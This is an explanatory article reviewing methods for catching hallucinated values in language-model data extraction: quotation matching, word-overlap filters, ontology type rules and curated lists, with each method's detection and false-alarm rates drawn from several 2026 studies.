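The paper's headline claim that SafePassage reduces hallucinations by up to 85% comes from the 85.7% in this table. If 100 of 1,000 extracted values were hallucinated, the best scorer would flag about 86 of them and miss 14, and it would also wrongly flag seven good values. GPT-4.1 costs roughly 2,000 times as much per check as the small model. Labelling the 500 human examples for training took about two hours, and without that training the small model missed nearly four in five hallucinations.

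A "hallucination" here is a value that its quotation doesn't support, even if the value is correct. One model extracted "Canada" as a location and quoted "refugee protection division" as support. Canada is a reasonable answer for a Canadian tribunal, but the quotation doesn't establish it. A supported value can also be wrong, because the scorer checks only the quoted passage and would miss a correction elsewhere in the document.

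Agand's ledger has two checks of this kind. One looks for the quotation in the source passage and, if it isn't there, for the quotation's main number. The other is supposed to stop the model from attaching a real number to a made-up label. It calculates how many of the label's words appear in the passage:

$$s = \frac{|M \cap T|}{|M|}$$

$M$ is the set of words in the label, leaving out common ones such as "net" and "total", and $T$ is the set of words in the passage. The software rejects the fact if the score is below 0.30. This is a low threshold, because a fact labelled "deferred tax liabilities" passes if the passage contains just one of the three words, and "tax" appears throughout most annual reports.

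The filter rejected 754 of 2,541 proposed facts, or 29.7%. It's hard to tell what caused the rejections, because the paper describes the checks in two ways. Its results section describes the second check as a fresh reading of the passage to confirm the number, company and period. We also can't tell from the rejection rate how many of the rejected facts were wrong.

A number from the neighbouring column of a table can pass both word-matching checks, because the number and the label both appear in the passage. Agand trained a small model to catch such errors in final answers, using examples with deliberately altered numbers, dates and names. It detected 83.6% of naturally occurring errors in the test set, but also rejected 18.5% of valid answers.

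A quotation may be genuine even if software can't find it in the source. Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract statements from 2,000 papers, each with a supporting passage. Software couldn't find 6.1% to 7.7% of the passages, depending on how close a match they required. Without the passages that interpreted tables and figures, the rate was 0.6% to 1.4%. Gemini and the software that converted the PDFs to text had often read the same table differently.

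Accuracy was 98.96% whether or not the statements with missing passages were removed. Removing them is still useful because a reader can then look up the passage behind every statement that remains.

### Using the table as a rule book

An ontology can also set rules for which statements make sense. In the climate study, the relation "has component" must connect a climate model to one of its parts. CESM2 is a climate model, and CAM6 is its part that simulates the atmosphere. If the language model reverses them, so that CAM6 has CESM2 as a component, software can reject the statement without checking the paper.

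This check removed 11,050 of the 39,964 extracted statements, more than any other step, but 93.4% of those it removed were correct according to the text. For example, one paper reports that the climate model MRI-CGCM3 produces a wind variable. The check removed this correct statement because the ontology allows only a component to produce a variable.

In the last step, Gemini 2.5 Flash removed statements that it classified as unsupported by their passages. The same model also assessed the final accuracy, which would be a serious weakness if human annotators hadn't reached almost the same result, accepting 625 of 631 statements in a sample. The annotators also accepted 79% of the rejected statements they checked, so reaching the high accuracy meant losing many good statements.

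In an October 2026 study, Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, tested directly whether such rules catch errors. They illustrate the possible outcomes with an invented ontology in which only people have birth dates and no city is a person:

| Question | What the model looks up | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| When was Dublin founded? | Dublin's date of birth | Flagged, correctly |
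| What is the population of Dublin? | Dublin's population | Flagged by mistake, because the ontology doesn't list "population" |
| Who founded Dublin? | People born in Dublin | Passed by mistake, because it breaks no rule |

In the main experiment, seven language models answered questions by writing queries for UniProt, a protein database. Rules from UniProt's expert-written ontology flagged 18.9% of the wrong answers and 16.8% of the correct ones, which is barely better than flagging at random. Rules derived from the data raised far fewer false alarms (3.5%) but caught only 8.2% of the wrong answers.

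Orzechowski and colleagues also introduced faults into correct queries. The expert-written rules caught 60.1% of the faults that changed the answer. A check for empty query results caught 79.2%, with no false alarms. Neither set of rules caught any of the 245 faults that changed the question's meaning, such as asking for the maximum instead of the minimum.

Many of the false alarms came from mismatches between the ontology and its own data. In an audit of 32 false alarms, the two annotators agreed that 17 came from a term missing from the ontology and another 11 from the check treating missing information as a violation. Developers should therefore test the rules on records they know to be correct before using the rules to reject anything.

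These rates come from database queries and may not carry over to document extraction, but type rules miss the same kind of error there. Recording hyperreflexia instead of hyporeflexia breaks no type rule, because both are valid findings.

### Why a value needs both checks

Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) show in *From Judgments to Issues* what happens when a value passes only one kind of check. They used DeepSeek V3 to extract legal issues from Italian tax judgments, along with the laws, earlier cases and legal principles the judge relied on. To verify a law or case, software searches the judgment for the same wording, then for the same standard identifier, then for the same number and year close together.

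Legal principles have no such numbers, so two tax-law experts drew up a list of 182. The software keeps a principle only if its name appears in the judgment and on the list. In 50 test judgments, the model extracted 29 principles, and 20 of them were wrong:

| Error | Number | In the judgment? | A recognised principle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another legal concept labelled as a principle | 12 | Yes | No |
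| A principle that the judgment doesn't cite | 8 | No | Yes |

The model mistook concepts like "fiscal residence" for principles. Checking against the document alone would have missed the first 12 errors, and checking against the list alone would probably have missed the other eight.

Across all citation types, the filter reduced hallucinations from 31 of 264 citations (11.7%) to 2 of 228 (0.9%). It also removed seven valid citations. The two remaining hallucinations were made-up cases whose number and year both happened to appear in the judgment, but with a different issuing authority.

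A value can pass both checks and still be wrong for its field. The experts considered only 72% to 74% of the remaining citations relevant to the issue the model had attached them to, although most of the others did appear in the judgment. A seizure code extracted from "no history of seizures" would also pass both checks and be wrong. Only a test of whether the document supports the value, such as SafePassage's third step, would catch that error.
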